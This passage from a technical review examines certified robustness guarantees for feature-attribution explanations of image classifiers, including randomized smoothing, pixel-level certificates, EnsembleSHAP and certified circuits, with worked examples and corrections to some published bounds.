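$$\mathbb E\big[\cos(100(x_1+\eta))\big]=e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100\,x_1)$$

For $\sigma=0.01$ the factor in front is 0.61, so the worst-case change falls from 2 to 1.21. For $\sigma=0.1$ the factor is below $10^{-21}$, so the averaged map is effectively $(0,\,0.5)$ everywhere.

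A deep network has no such formula, but its averaged attribution can be certified without one. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud, and those of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud moved by $\delta$. Where the clouds overlap, both averages use the same points. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 0.03, the clouds share 88 per cent of their weight, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.12, regardless of the number of pixels. Averaging therefore gives the attribution a finite Lipschitz constant, which raw saliency maps lack in practice, according to Sarpong and Commey.

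Knowing the current average $p$ gives a tighter limit. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. After any perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$, the new average $p'$ satisfies

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)\le p'\le\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives these limits for class probabilities and notes that they hold for any architecture and any value of $x$. The lower limit comes from the worst-case function with average $p$, which is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The perturbation pushes the cloud straight across that boundary.

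### A certificate for the ranking

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses these limits to certify top-k overlap. It takes the absolute values of the saliency map, divides them by the largest so that every score lies between 0 and 1, and averages the scores over Gaussian noise.

Suppose one pixel has an averaged score of 0.9, with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Its score can't fall below

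$$\Phi(1.28-0.3)\approx0.84$$

But a rival pixel may rise while this one falls, so Levine and colleagues subtract $\varepsilon/\sigma$ twice:

$$L(0.9)=\Phi(1.28-0.6)\approx0.75$$

This floor of 0.75 is the highest score another pixel can have at the start with no risk of overtaking. In the worst case, the two pixels' scores meet at 0.84.

To certify a whole ranking, write $\bar h_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest averaged score. If

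$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}(x)\big)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)\ge\bar h_{[2k-i]}(x)$$

then at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels stay in the top $k$. For $k=100$ and $i=80$, the condition compares the 80th score with the 120th. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that fewer than 80 of the original top 100 stay. Then at least 21 newcomers have entered.
2. All the newcomers originally ranked 101st or lower, so at least one of them ranked 121st or lower.
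3. The condition guarantees that the original top 80 still score at least as high as that newcomer.
4. Since the newcomer is in the new top 100, all 80 of them must be there too, which contradicts the first step.

The argument needs only the 121st score, not the 120th. This matters when $i=k$, because the published condition then compares a score with itself and fails for any $\varepsilon>0$. It can therefore never certify that all $k$ pixels stay. The proof also works with $2k-i+1$ in place of $2k-i$, which would make that certificate possible.

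Nobody can compute the averages exactly. A program draws $m$ noisy copies and averages those, and the result may be off by some amount $c$. For $n$ scores and a confidence of $p$,

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2m}}$$

limits the error of all the scores at once. The floor then drops twice more, because the pixel's own score may be too high by $c$ and the rival's too low by $c$. An ImageNet photograph has $n=150{,}528$ values. At 95 per cent confidence, the pixel with a score of 0.9 fares as follows:

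| Noisy copies | Correction $c$ | Highest safe starting score for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.395 | none (−0.12) |

Smilkov and colleagues recommended 50 copies for SmoothGrad. That is enough for a clean picture but too few for a useful certificate, because certifying against even a tiny perturbation would require a gap of 0.79 between two scores on a scale of 0 to 1. Halving $c$ takes four times as many copies. The number of pixels matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

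Levine and colleagues got vacuous bounds for SmoothGrad even with 8,192 copies. A version that averages squared gradients did no better, and its highest certified overlap was 0.023 per cent. This is probably because of how the scores are scaled. If a few extreme gradients set the top of the scale, nearly all the other scores fall close to zero, and gaps of the required 0.06 are rare.

To fix this, Levine and colleagues sparsified each noisy map before averaging, for example by setting the largest 10 per cent of its entries to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's averaged score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in the top 10 per cent, so one extreme gradient can no longer compress the others into a narrow range. A relaxed variant that keeps intermediate values supports this explanation. It gave nearly vacuous bounds until they clipped the top 1 per cent of entries to the same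 value, after which it did almost as well as full sparsification.

Sparsifying also lets us bound how far a single pixel can fall in rank. A pixel that makes the top tenth in at least half of the noisy copies has a score of at least 0.5, and with the figures above, that score has a guaranteed minimum of 0.22 under perturbation. The scores in a sparsified map add up to a tenth of the number of pixel values, so fewer than 46 per cent of the scores can exceed 0.22. With 95 per cent confidence, the pixel therefore stays in the top 46 per cent under every perturbation of the stated size, though this is a much weaker guarantee than staying in the top tenth.

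The certificates cover only small perturbations. Levine and colleagues certified 64 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50 for $\varepsilon=0.03$. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size can change one colour value by about eight grey levels, or every value by about a fiftieth of a grey level. For the much larger perturbations in their attack tests on CIFAR-10, they say the certificate appears to be loose. In those tests the relaxed variant resisted attacks much better than SmoothGrad and about as well as the version with squared gradients. The squared-gradient version had negligible certificates on ImageNet, so a certificate that guarantees almost nothing is not evidence that a map is fragile.

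The 95 per cent is the probability, over random draws of the noise, that the bound holds for every perturbation, including those that flip the label. The theorem compares the sampled map of one image with the exact average map of the other, so comparing two sampled maps on a screen introduces a second sampling error.

### Certifying one pixel at a time

A certified overlap of 80 per cent leaves open which pixels are safe. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, raise this objection to all earlier certificates that produce one number per image, and add that a few unstable pixels can drag the number down. They borrow a method from image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Here there are two classes, important and unimportant:

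1. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and compute the attribution each time.
2. In each map, label the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, test whether one label occurs with a probability above 0.75. The test allows for sampling error at a confidence of 99.9 per cent.
4. If it passes, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise, abstain.

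The certified radius is the same for every pixel that passes:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.67\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma=0.15$ this gives $R=0.10$, the default. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require noise of about 0.25 and 0.33 at the same threshold.

Their theorem promises that the output for a certified pixel stays the same within this radius, which is slightly too strong. Take the pixel that is important in 90 per cent of noisy copies. A perturbation of 0.10 can reduce this to

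$$\Phi\Big(1.28-\frac{0.10}{0.15}\Big)\approx0.73$$

which is below the threshold, so the procedure might abstain on the perturbed image. The share can't fall below one half, though. The guarantee is that "important" remains the majority label, and a certified pixel never switches to a certified "unimportant". The same correction applies to the localisation score below, which Anani and colleagues describe as constant within the radius.

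They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. To limit computation, they used only 100 images, all of which ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. They computed each attribution twice, once for the input pixels and once for the network's last spatial layer, which gives a coarse map that they enlarged to the image's size.

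Among maps computed at the input, RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the largest share of certified pixels at all three radii. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules, came second. The share was close to zero for the other backpropagation methods, including the saliency map, input×gradient and IG, the methods that most of the attacks and defences in this field deal with. Their noisy maps differ so much from one another that hardly any pixels are certified, even with averaging.

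Every method did better at the last layer. The saliency map at this layer is an almost constant grid pattern whatever the image shows, so its share on the convolutional networks, one of the highest of any method, is meaningless.

Another weakness of the share of certified pixels is that it counts pixels certified as unimportant. If a method ranked pixels at random on every noisy copy, then with $K=10$ each pixel would land outside the top 10 per cent in 90 per cent of the copies, which is above the threshold of 0.75. Given enough samples, the procedure would certify the whole image as unimportant and report a share of 100 per cent. At $K=30$, the setting in which Anani and colleagues compared all five models, it would certify no pixels for this method, because 70 per cent is below the threshold.

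To test whether the certified pixels are in the right place, they built two-by-two grids of images from different classes and asked for an explanation of one class. The certified localisation score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall in that class's quarter of the grid, so guessing gives 25 per cent. At $K=10$, RISE, LRP and occlusion (which slides a blank patch over the image) scored almost perfectly at the input, as did Grad-CAM and the older method CAM at the last layer. The saliency map had the highest score at the input for $R=0.10$, but that score was based on the very few pixels it could certify, and at the last layer the map did no better than chance.

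To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the certified important pixels, most important first, and tracked the model's confidence. At the input, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop and Grad-CAM the smallest. But the number of deleted pixels varies by method. A method that abstains on almost every pixel leaves few to delete, so it will score poorly even if its few certified pixels are well chosen. At the last layer, the first deletion flipped the prediction for most methods, including the saliency map with its grid pattern. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network regardless of what the pixels show.

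They conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance, and the evidence supports this for the radii they tested, which are small for images of this size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value by one grey level changes the image by 1.52 in $\ell_2$ norm, about seven times the largest radius. To cover that shift at a threshold of 0.75, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.3, more than twice the range from black to white.

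### The overlap of two balls

In their 2024 follow-up, Wang and Kong certify the angle between two attributions instead of the ranking. They had already stopped using curvature at a single point, and smoothing lets them avoid second derivatives. Their noise is uniform over an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$, so the smoothed attribution $h(x)$ is the average of the original $g$ over the ball around $x$.

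Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the ball. The region that the old and new balls share contributes equally to both averages, so only the two leftover crescents matter. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the combined volume of the crescents. If no attribution vector in the region is longer than $M$, then

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\le A,\qquad A=M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

This part is correct, and it assumes nothing about the network except that $M$ exists. Wang and Kong then turn the distance into a cosine:

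$$\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\ge\frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2+A^2}}$$

This second part is wrong. The formula describes a displacement at right angles to $h(x)$, but one that also points slightly backwards turns the vector further. Let $h(x)=(5,0)$ and $A=3$. The perpendicular displacement $(0,3)$ gives a cosine of $5/\sqrt{34}\approx0.86$, which is Wang and Kong's bound. The displacement $(-1.8,\,2.4)$ also has length 3, but it leads to $(3.2,\,2.4)$, and the cosine is 0.80. The true minimum is

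$$\sqrt{1-\frac{A^2}{\|h(x)\|_2^2}}\qquad\text{for }A<\|h(x)\|_2$$

It is the same geometry that they used correctly in 2023. Once $A$ reaches the length of $h(x)$, no positive bound is left.

Wang and Kong make an error in their appendix when they look for the worst angle $\theta$ between the displacement and $h(x)$. They set a derivative to zero and give the solution as $\cos\theta=0$, but the solution to their equation is $\cos\theta=-a/\|h(x)\|_2$, where $a$ is the length of the displacement.

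For small $A$ the two formulas nearly agree, so the mistake might have been harmless. But the stated formula equals 0.71 when $A=\|h(x)\|_2$, and all the lower bounds that Wang and Kong report for fixed perturbation sizes are below that:

| Data set | ε | Published cosine bounds | As angles | Most the formula can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.64 | 73° to 50° | 0.46 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 0.30 to 0.54 | 72° to 58° | 0.45 |
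| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 75° to 72° | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 80° to 76° | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 80° to 78° | 0.45 |

Each of these values implies that $A$ is larger than $\|h(x)\|_2$, so none of them follows from the argument. They would have been weak guarantees even if they did, because two unrelated vectors are typically about 90° apart in high dimensions, and a bound of 80° excludes little more than unrelated vectors.

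The last column follows from two facts. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so $M$ is at least $\|h(x)\|_2$, and in high dimensions the balls hardly overlap. Two intervals of radius 1 whose centres are 0.5 apart share 75 per cent of their length, but two balls with the same radius and shift in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image share about a trillionth of their volume. Even at the largest radius tested, 3.5, the overlap is only 4.5 per cent, so $V_U/V_S$ is close to 2 and the formula can't exceed $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$. Some of the MNIST values exceed this limit, so the $M$ used to compute them must have been smaller than the length of at least one of the vectors it was supposed to bound.

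The source of that $M$ is unclear. Wang and Kong call IG "well-bounded due to the axiom of completeness", but completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. For example, the vector $(100,\,-99.5)$ sums to 0.5 but has a length of 141.

For ImageNet the overlap is effectively zero at every radius they list. The smoothed attributions before and after the perturbation are then averages over separate regions, and the argument doesn't relate them to each other. The formula would give the same bound for two unrelated images, such as photographs of a dog and a lorry. Since a network could have opposite attributions in two separate regions, no positive bound can follow from $M$ and the overlap alone.

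An extra condition would rescue the stated formula. If the displacement never points backwards, so that

$$h(x)^\top\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big)\ge0$$

then the right angle really is the worst case. Wang and Kong don't state this condition, and it can't hold in general. The original image is also a perturbation of the perturbed one, so the condition would have to hold with the two images swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives $-\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2^2\ge0$, which is true only if the two attributions are identical.

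In another set of results, the paper fixes the cosine and solves for the largest safe perturbation. These results are easier to correct, because a target cosine of 0.8 requires $A=0.75\,\|h(x)\|_2$, and the correct bound for that $A$ is 0.66. The corresponding angle is 49° instead of 37°. But the printed perturbation sizes have the same problem with $M$. For MNIST and a radius of 3.5, they are between 0.43 and 0.45, whereas the formula allows at most 0.12.

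Wang and Kong report testing 200,000 attacked MNIST images for each combination of radius and perturbation size, and none broke the bound. The largest turn the bound allows ranges from 50° to 73°, depending on the model and the setting. The tests are therefore decent evidence that smoothed IG seldom turns by more than about 73° under this attack, but they don't replace the missing step in the proof.

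They also computed a competing certificate by Kumar and Goldstein, which they dismiss as too loose. For smoothed saliency maps on an MNIST model trained with IG-NORM, it limits one minus the cosine to 1.21 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which means an angle of at most 102°, and to 2.00 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, which excludes almost nothing. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, their own formula gives 66° for the same model at its smallest radius, but it is hard to see this as an advantage when no valid proof supports the formula.

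A corrected version of the overlap argument would need much more noise. Guaranteeing a cosine of 0.8 against a perturbation of 0.5 requires the two balls to overlap by at least 70 per cent, even in the best case, where $M=\|h(x)\|_2$. On ImageNet that takes a radius of about 250, or noise with a standard deviation of 0.65 in every pixel value. Wang and Kong used a radius of 3.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.009, or about two grey levels.

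### A different explanation

All these certificates apply to the smoothed attribution, not the original. In the sine example, smoothing with $\sigma=0.1$ changes the map at the origin from $(1,\,0.5)$ to $(0,\,0.5)$, and the new map hardly changes under any perturbation. This stability does not limit how far the original map can change.

Whether the new map still explains the model depends on how the averaging works. The original SmoothGrad averages the gradients with their signs, and because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, the result is the exact saliency map of another model, whose class score is the original score averaged over noise. In the sine example, that smoothed score is $1+0.5\,x_2$, whose gradient is indeed $(0,\,0.5)$. The explanation is as faithful as any saliency map if the smoothed model also makes the predictions. If the original model makes them,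 the map describes typical slopes nearby, which may or may not be what the user wants.

The certificates of Levine and colleagues and Anani and colleagues don't have this interpretation, because they sparsify before they average, which can reverse the ranking. In the sine example with $\sigma=0.1$, the first slope is larger in absolute value in two thirds of the noisy copies. Keeping only the larger slope in each copy and averaging gives $(0.67,\,0.33)$, which ranks the first feature higher, while the signed average $(0,\,0.5)$ ranks the second higher. Both maps are stable, and the ranking condition (in the form that its proof needs) certifies that the first feature still ranks higher in the sparsified map for all perturbations up to 0.03. But moving 0.1 along the second feature changes the margin by 0.05, while moving the same distance along the first changes it by at most 0.01.

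Evidence from real networks is mixed. Wang and Kong measured localisation on 5,000 ImageNet images with the uncertified version of the grid test. IG scored 0.402 without smoothing, 0.409 with uniform smoothing and 0.411 with Gaussian smoothing, so smoothing did not worsen localisation in this test. But Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity of the methods they compared. Anani and colleagues found that certified localisation at the input was often better than uncertified localisation. They suggest that certification discards misplaced evidence, which is plausible, but it also discards every pixel on which the procedure abstains.

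Smoothing doesn't always help against attacks either. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Kong attacked IG with and without uniform smoothing of radius 0.5. For an ordinarily trained model, smoothing raised the top-k overlap from 47 to 53 per cent. For a model trained with IG-NORM, it lowered the overlap from 71 to 67 per cent, and for one trained with TRADES, from 68 to 65 per cent.

Sparsifying a map discards the signs and sizes of its scores, so a pixel just inside the top 10 per cent counts as much as the highest-scored one. Anani and colleagues recover some of the ranking by overlaying the certified maps for 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. But for maps computed at the input, noise shuffles the ranks so much that the finest levels are the hardest to certify.

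More noise gives a larger certified radius, but the model can then barely recognise the images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same trade-off for smoothed classifiers, where too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an ImageNet-sized image, noise with $\sigma=0.15$ typically has a length of 58, while the certified radius is 0.10.

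These certificates also need many samples. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 gradients per image. Anani and colleagues need only 100 attributions because they only have to show that a share exceeds 0.75, but RISE itself evaluates 6,000 masked images per attribution, so one certified map takes 600,000 passes through the network. A hundred samples are also too few for stricter thresholds. At 0.95, every method's certified share fell to zero, because a pixel whose true share is exactly 0.95 has a 0.6 per cent chance of being important in all 100 copies, and the test allows an error of only 0.1 per cent. Wang and Kong draw 100,000 samples by default and report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. That would be more than 6,600 attributions a second on one graphics card, so the timing may refer to fewer samples.

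### Later work

Anani and colleagues mention two extensions of the ranking certificate, both from 2022. Liu and colleagues extended the bound to other norms and tightened it with tools from differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in a database. Chen and colleagues proved bounds on the stability of the ranking among the top pixels.

In August 2026, Shakhovska and colleagues proposed a statistical certificate. They smooth the explanation map, sample neighbours of each input, and compute the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. They then use conformal calibration to derive, from the upper tail of these ratios, a limit that a new case will stay within with a chosen probability. The method needs no constant from the network and no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

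It does need exchangeability, meaning that the new case must arise in the same way as the calibration cases. Sensor noise might satisfy this, but neighbours chosen by an attacker searching for the worst one do not, so the limit applies to typical neighbours and does not bound the worst-case deviation. Shakhovska and colleagues point out that smoothing alone would also give a worst-case limit for deep networks, by the overlap argument above, but they treat it as an optional way to tighten the statistical limit.

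*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies noise and abstention to circuits rather than attributions. A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. The method randomly deletes examples from a dataset instead of adding noise to an image, and certifies which components belong to the circuit when someone edits a limited number of the dataset's examples.

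## Guarantees of other properties of explanations

Some certificates for explanations do not limit how far an attribution can move when the input changes slightly. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove that a prediction stays the same when the model is given a few features beyond those the explanation marks as important. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, estimate how often it stays the same. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, guarantee that an explanation includes some of the features an attacker has changed. *Certified Circuits* deals with edits to the examples researchers use to find part of a network. Shakhovska and colleagues propose a limit for inputs that resemble earlier ones.

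| Work | What may vary | What is guaranteed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | up to $r$ features added to the marked ones | the class stays the same | certain, for a smoothed model |
| Jin and colleagues | the same, but added at random | how often the class stays the same | chosen by the user |
| Wang and Jia | up to $T$ features, changed so that the class flips | some of them are among the highest-scored | 99% |
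| *Certified Circuits* | up to $r$ examples in a data set | which components belong to a circuit | 99.9% |
| Shakhovska and colleagues | a new case that resembles the calibration cases | the explanation's rate of change stays below a limit | chosen by the user |

### Revealing more of the input

In the first two works, an explanation is a set of marked features, usually the top 25 per cent by some attribution method. One such method, SHAP, scores a feature by its average effect on the output as features are added to the input in different orders. Xue and colleagues test an explanation by blanking out all other features and running the model on what is left. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the photograph that SHAP had marked, but revealing one more patch changed its answer to "axolotl".

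Let the mask $\alpha$ have a 1 for each marked feature and a 0 for the others. Xue and colleagues call an explanation incrementally stable, with radius $r$, when no addition of up to $r$ features changes the class. In symbols, each enlarged mask $\alpha'$ must satisfy

$$f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)$$

where $\cong$ means that both sides give the same class. Checking every possible addition is hopeless without a small $r$. An image with 64 patches, 16 of them marked, has $2^{48}$ possible additions, or about 281 trillion.

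Xue and colleagues therefore smooth the model. They average its class probabilities over copies of the input in which each feature stays visible with probability $\lambda$, and they construct the copies so that 64 of them give the exact average. With $\lambda=1/4$, each patch is visible in 16 of the 64 copies. Revealing one more patch affects only those 16, so no class probability can change by more than 1/4. The leading class may lose that much while the runner-up gains it, which gives a certified radius of

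$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

rounded down, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two highest class probabilities when only the marked features are present. This works for any network and covers every choice of added features.

However, the radius is small. Since $p_A-p_B$ is at most 1, $r$ is at most 2 patches for $\lambda=1/4$ and 4 for $\lambda=1/8$. Reducing $\lambda$ further hides too much of the image. With 16 marked patches and $\lambda=1/8$, the network already receives only two patches at a time on average.

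In tests on ImageNet and on the sentiment of tweets, smoothing reduced accuracy most for a ResNet-50 and less for a vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa. Xue and colleagues also certified the reverse procedure, which starts from the whole input and removes unmarked features. Those radii were larger, because the model is more confident when given more of the input. Attacks on 250 images often failed to change the class even when they could alter up to half of the patches, and Xue and colleagues infer that their certificates are conservative. That is plausible, but weak attacks could also explain the failures.

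The guarantee is useful to someone who wants to know whether the marked features are enough for the prediction, but it does not limit how far the attribution can move. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish and the model needs only one of them. If an attack moves the marked region from the left fish to the right one, the two explanations do not overlap, yet both can be stable in this sense. An explanation that marks the whole image is also stable.

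### How often the prediction survives

Jin and colleagues call the 2023 property hard stability and relax it to a probability. Their stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\big]$$

where $\alpha'$ is a random addition of at most $r$ features. They estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a set of at most $r$ unmarked features, with every such set equally likely.
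2. Reveal these features along with the marked ones, and run the model.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and compute the share of runs that kept the class.

The method needs no smoothing, so the result applies to the original model. For the estimate to be within $\epsilon$ of the true rate with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

If every run keeps the class, the reasoning about failed attacks applies, and fewer runs are enough to conclude that at most a share $\epsilon$ of all additions would change it:

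$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

| Error $\epsilon$ | Confidence | Runs to estimate the rate | Runs if all keep the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 150 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 | 459 |

These numbers depend on neither the size of the network nor the number of features.

Jin and colleagues describe the second formula as a way to certify hard stability, but hard stability concerns every possible addition, and the formula covers only a randomly drawn one. Their images have 196 patches, 49 of them marked, so there are 529,544 ways to add at most three more. If exactly one of these changes the class, the explanation is not hard stable, but 459 random draws would miss that addition more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If one particular patch changes the class whenever it is added, the stability rate is still 98 per cent, because only 2 per cent of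 the possible additions contain that patch.

Large additions also dominate the average because they far outnumber small ones. At $r=3$, 98 per cent of the draws add exactly three patches. At $r=100$, a typical draw adds about 74 of the 147 unmarked patches, since most of the possible sets are roughly that size. The rate at $r=100$ is therefore almost the same as with no limit, and is little evidence of what happens when someone adds only a few patches.

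They tested three vision models on 2,000 ImageNet images, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. On images, SHAP and LIME had the highest stability rates. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden copies of the input.) Gradient-based methods had lower rates, but all the methods beat a random selection of patches. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart.

The rates stayed well above zero for additions far larger than multiplicative smoothing can cover, so Jin and colleagues conclude that their certificates are stronger. But they compare a rate over random additions with a guarantee for every addition, which doesn't show that one certificate is stronger than the other. Their method does have the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

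They also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate, especially for ResNets. To explain this, they write the model's score as a sum of contributions from groups of features, where a group contributes only when all its features are visible. Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a group of $m$ features by $\lambda^m$, so it shrinks the contributions of the largest groups the most. They prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the stability rate from $1-Q/\gamma$ to $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ depends on these contributions and $\gamma$ is the distance from the score to the decision boundary. For $Q/\gamma=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the bound rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

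But the theorem uses the same $\gamma$ before and after smoothing. If the score is a plain sum over features and the boundary is at zero, smoothing shrinks $\gamma$ by the same factor $\lambda$, and the improvement disappears.

### Finding the features that an attacker changed

Attribution attacks change the explanation but keep the predicted class. Wang and Jia consider an attacker who changes the class while trying to keep the explanation from looking suspicious. The label constraint excludes perturbations that change the class, so their guarantee covers different attacks from a bound on the worst-case deviation.

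The method applies to a particular kind of ensemble. It draws many random subsets of $k$ of the input's $d$ features, has a base model classify each subset, and takes a vote. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac1d\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat y\mid i\in z\big)$$

where $z$ is a random subset, $h(z)$ is its vote and $\hat y$ is the winning class. Apart from the factor $1/d$, this is the share of subsets containing the feature that vote for the winner. The scores add up to the winner's share of the vote, and computing them takes almost no extra time because the votes already exist.

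An example shows why an attacker's changes stand out. Suppose the vote over four-word subsets of a 20-word sentence is 60 to 40 for "positive", with the same split among the subsets containing any given word. An attacker then changes one word to make "negative" win.

1. The word is in 20 per cent of the subsets, and only those can change their vote.
2. To close the gap, at least 10 per cent of all subsets must switch to "negative". That is half of the subsets containing the word.
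3. Among the subsets containing the word, the share voting "negative" therefore rises from 40 to at least 90 per cent.
4. Any other word shares only 3/19 of its subsets with the changed one, so its "negative" share can rise from 40 to at most 56 per cent.

The changed word must now have the highest score. The theorem extends this reasoning to $T$ changed features and gives a minimum number of them that must be among the $e$ highest-scored features. The confidence is 99 per cent because the votes are estimated from 10,000 subsets, which introduces some error.

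Wang and Jia tested this on images, with subsets containing 5 per cent of the patches and explanations listing the top 5 per cent. The table gives the average share of changed patches that the explanation is guaranteed to include:

| Data set | Accuracy | 1 changed patch | 3 changed patches | 5 changed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
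| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These averages probably include many images on which no such attack can succeed. A single patch is in 5 per cent of the subsets, so changing it can overturn a lead of at most 10 percentage points. When the vote is unanimous, the theorem's condition for one changed patch is easily met, and the image counts as 100 per cent detection even though changing one patch could not alter the prediction. An average over only the images whose prediction an attacker could change would be more informative.

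On film reviews with planted trigger words, the five words with the highest EnsembleSHAP scores included 89 per cent of the triggers, compared with 49 per cent for Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. The comparison gives EnsembleSHAP an advantage, because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the base model, not the ensemble.

The guarantee helps someone who already knows that an input has been tampered with and wants to find the changes. The explanation of an untouched input also lists $e$ features, so one can't tell from the list alone whether there was an attack.

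### Edits to the examples behind a circuit

To find the circuit that recognises crocodiles, say, researchers run a search algorithm on a set of crocodile photographs. *Certified Circuits* repeats the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every photograph with probability $p$. It certifies a neuron or connection as part of the circuit if the probability that a search includes it is above a threshold $\tau$. The number of edits it can tolerate is

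$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

This follows from an overlap argument like the one for smoothed attributions. If someone inserts, removes or replaces $r$ photographs, a search deletes all the affected ones with probability $p^r$, and the remaining photographs are the same as before the change. The share of searches that include a component can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$, and it stays at or above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge0.5$.

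In the main vision experiments, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, so the certificate covers a single edit. The largest reported radius, 59, requires deleting almost 99 per cent of the examples before each search.

As with pixel-level certificates, the theorem's guarantee is slightly too strong, because one edit can lower a component's share from 0.95 to 0.55, and the method would then abstain.

On ImageNet, certified circuits in a ResNet-101 reached 95 per cent accuracy with 34 per cent of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83 per cent with 70 per cent of the components. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94 per cent, ordinary circuits 60 per cent and the full network 7 per cent.

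The last comparison is misleading, because the test for each circuit uses only images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The results for GPT-2 Small are easier to interpret. On a task that requires comparing numbers, the certified circuit kept full accuracy with 1 per cent of the connections, while the ordinary one needed 4 per cent.

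This certificate shows whether a circuit depends on the particular examples collected. It holds the network fixed and does not cover noise in an input. *Certified Circuits* mentions concurrent work by Hadad and colleagues that verifies a fixed circuit under small input changes, but only for small models.

### Equal predictions, different explanations

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that no amount of testing predictions can replace a test of the explanation. Their separation theorem rests on a construction that takes one line. Consider two linear models:

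$$s(x)=3x_1+4x_2,\qquad s'(x)=3x_1+4x_2+12x_3$$

Suppose $x_3$ is zero in all the available test data. The models then give the same score on every test input, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. But their saliency maps are $(3,4,0)$ and $(3,4,12)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.38. If an attacker or a change in the environment sets $x_3$ to 1, the second model's score rises by 12.

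The theorem allows any gap between the explanations and any loss of accuracy below one half. In a synthetic test, both models were 82 per cent accurate on the certification data, but the second model's accuracy fell to 41 per cent once the hidden feature became active.

The proof is correct, but Shakhovska and colleagues draw two conclusions from it that go too far. One is that certified robustness of predictions cannot distinguish the models. In a linear model, the predicted class stays the same within a distance equal to the score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is 5 for the first model and 13 for the second, so a robustness certificate that covers changes to $x_3$ would differ clearly between them.

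They also conclude that no one can certify a model against such failures through an interface that returns only the model's outputs. But a user could send an input with $x_3=1$ and see the score change. The theorem is limited to predictions on the certification data, so it excludes this test.

"Fidelity" in the theorem means similarity to the map of a trusted reference model. The map $(3,4,12)$ is entirely faithful to the second model. The theorem compares two models and does not include a perturbation size, so it sets no limit on how far either model's attribution can move.

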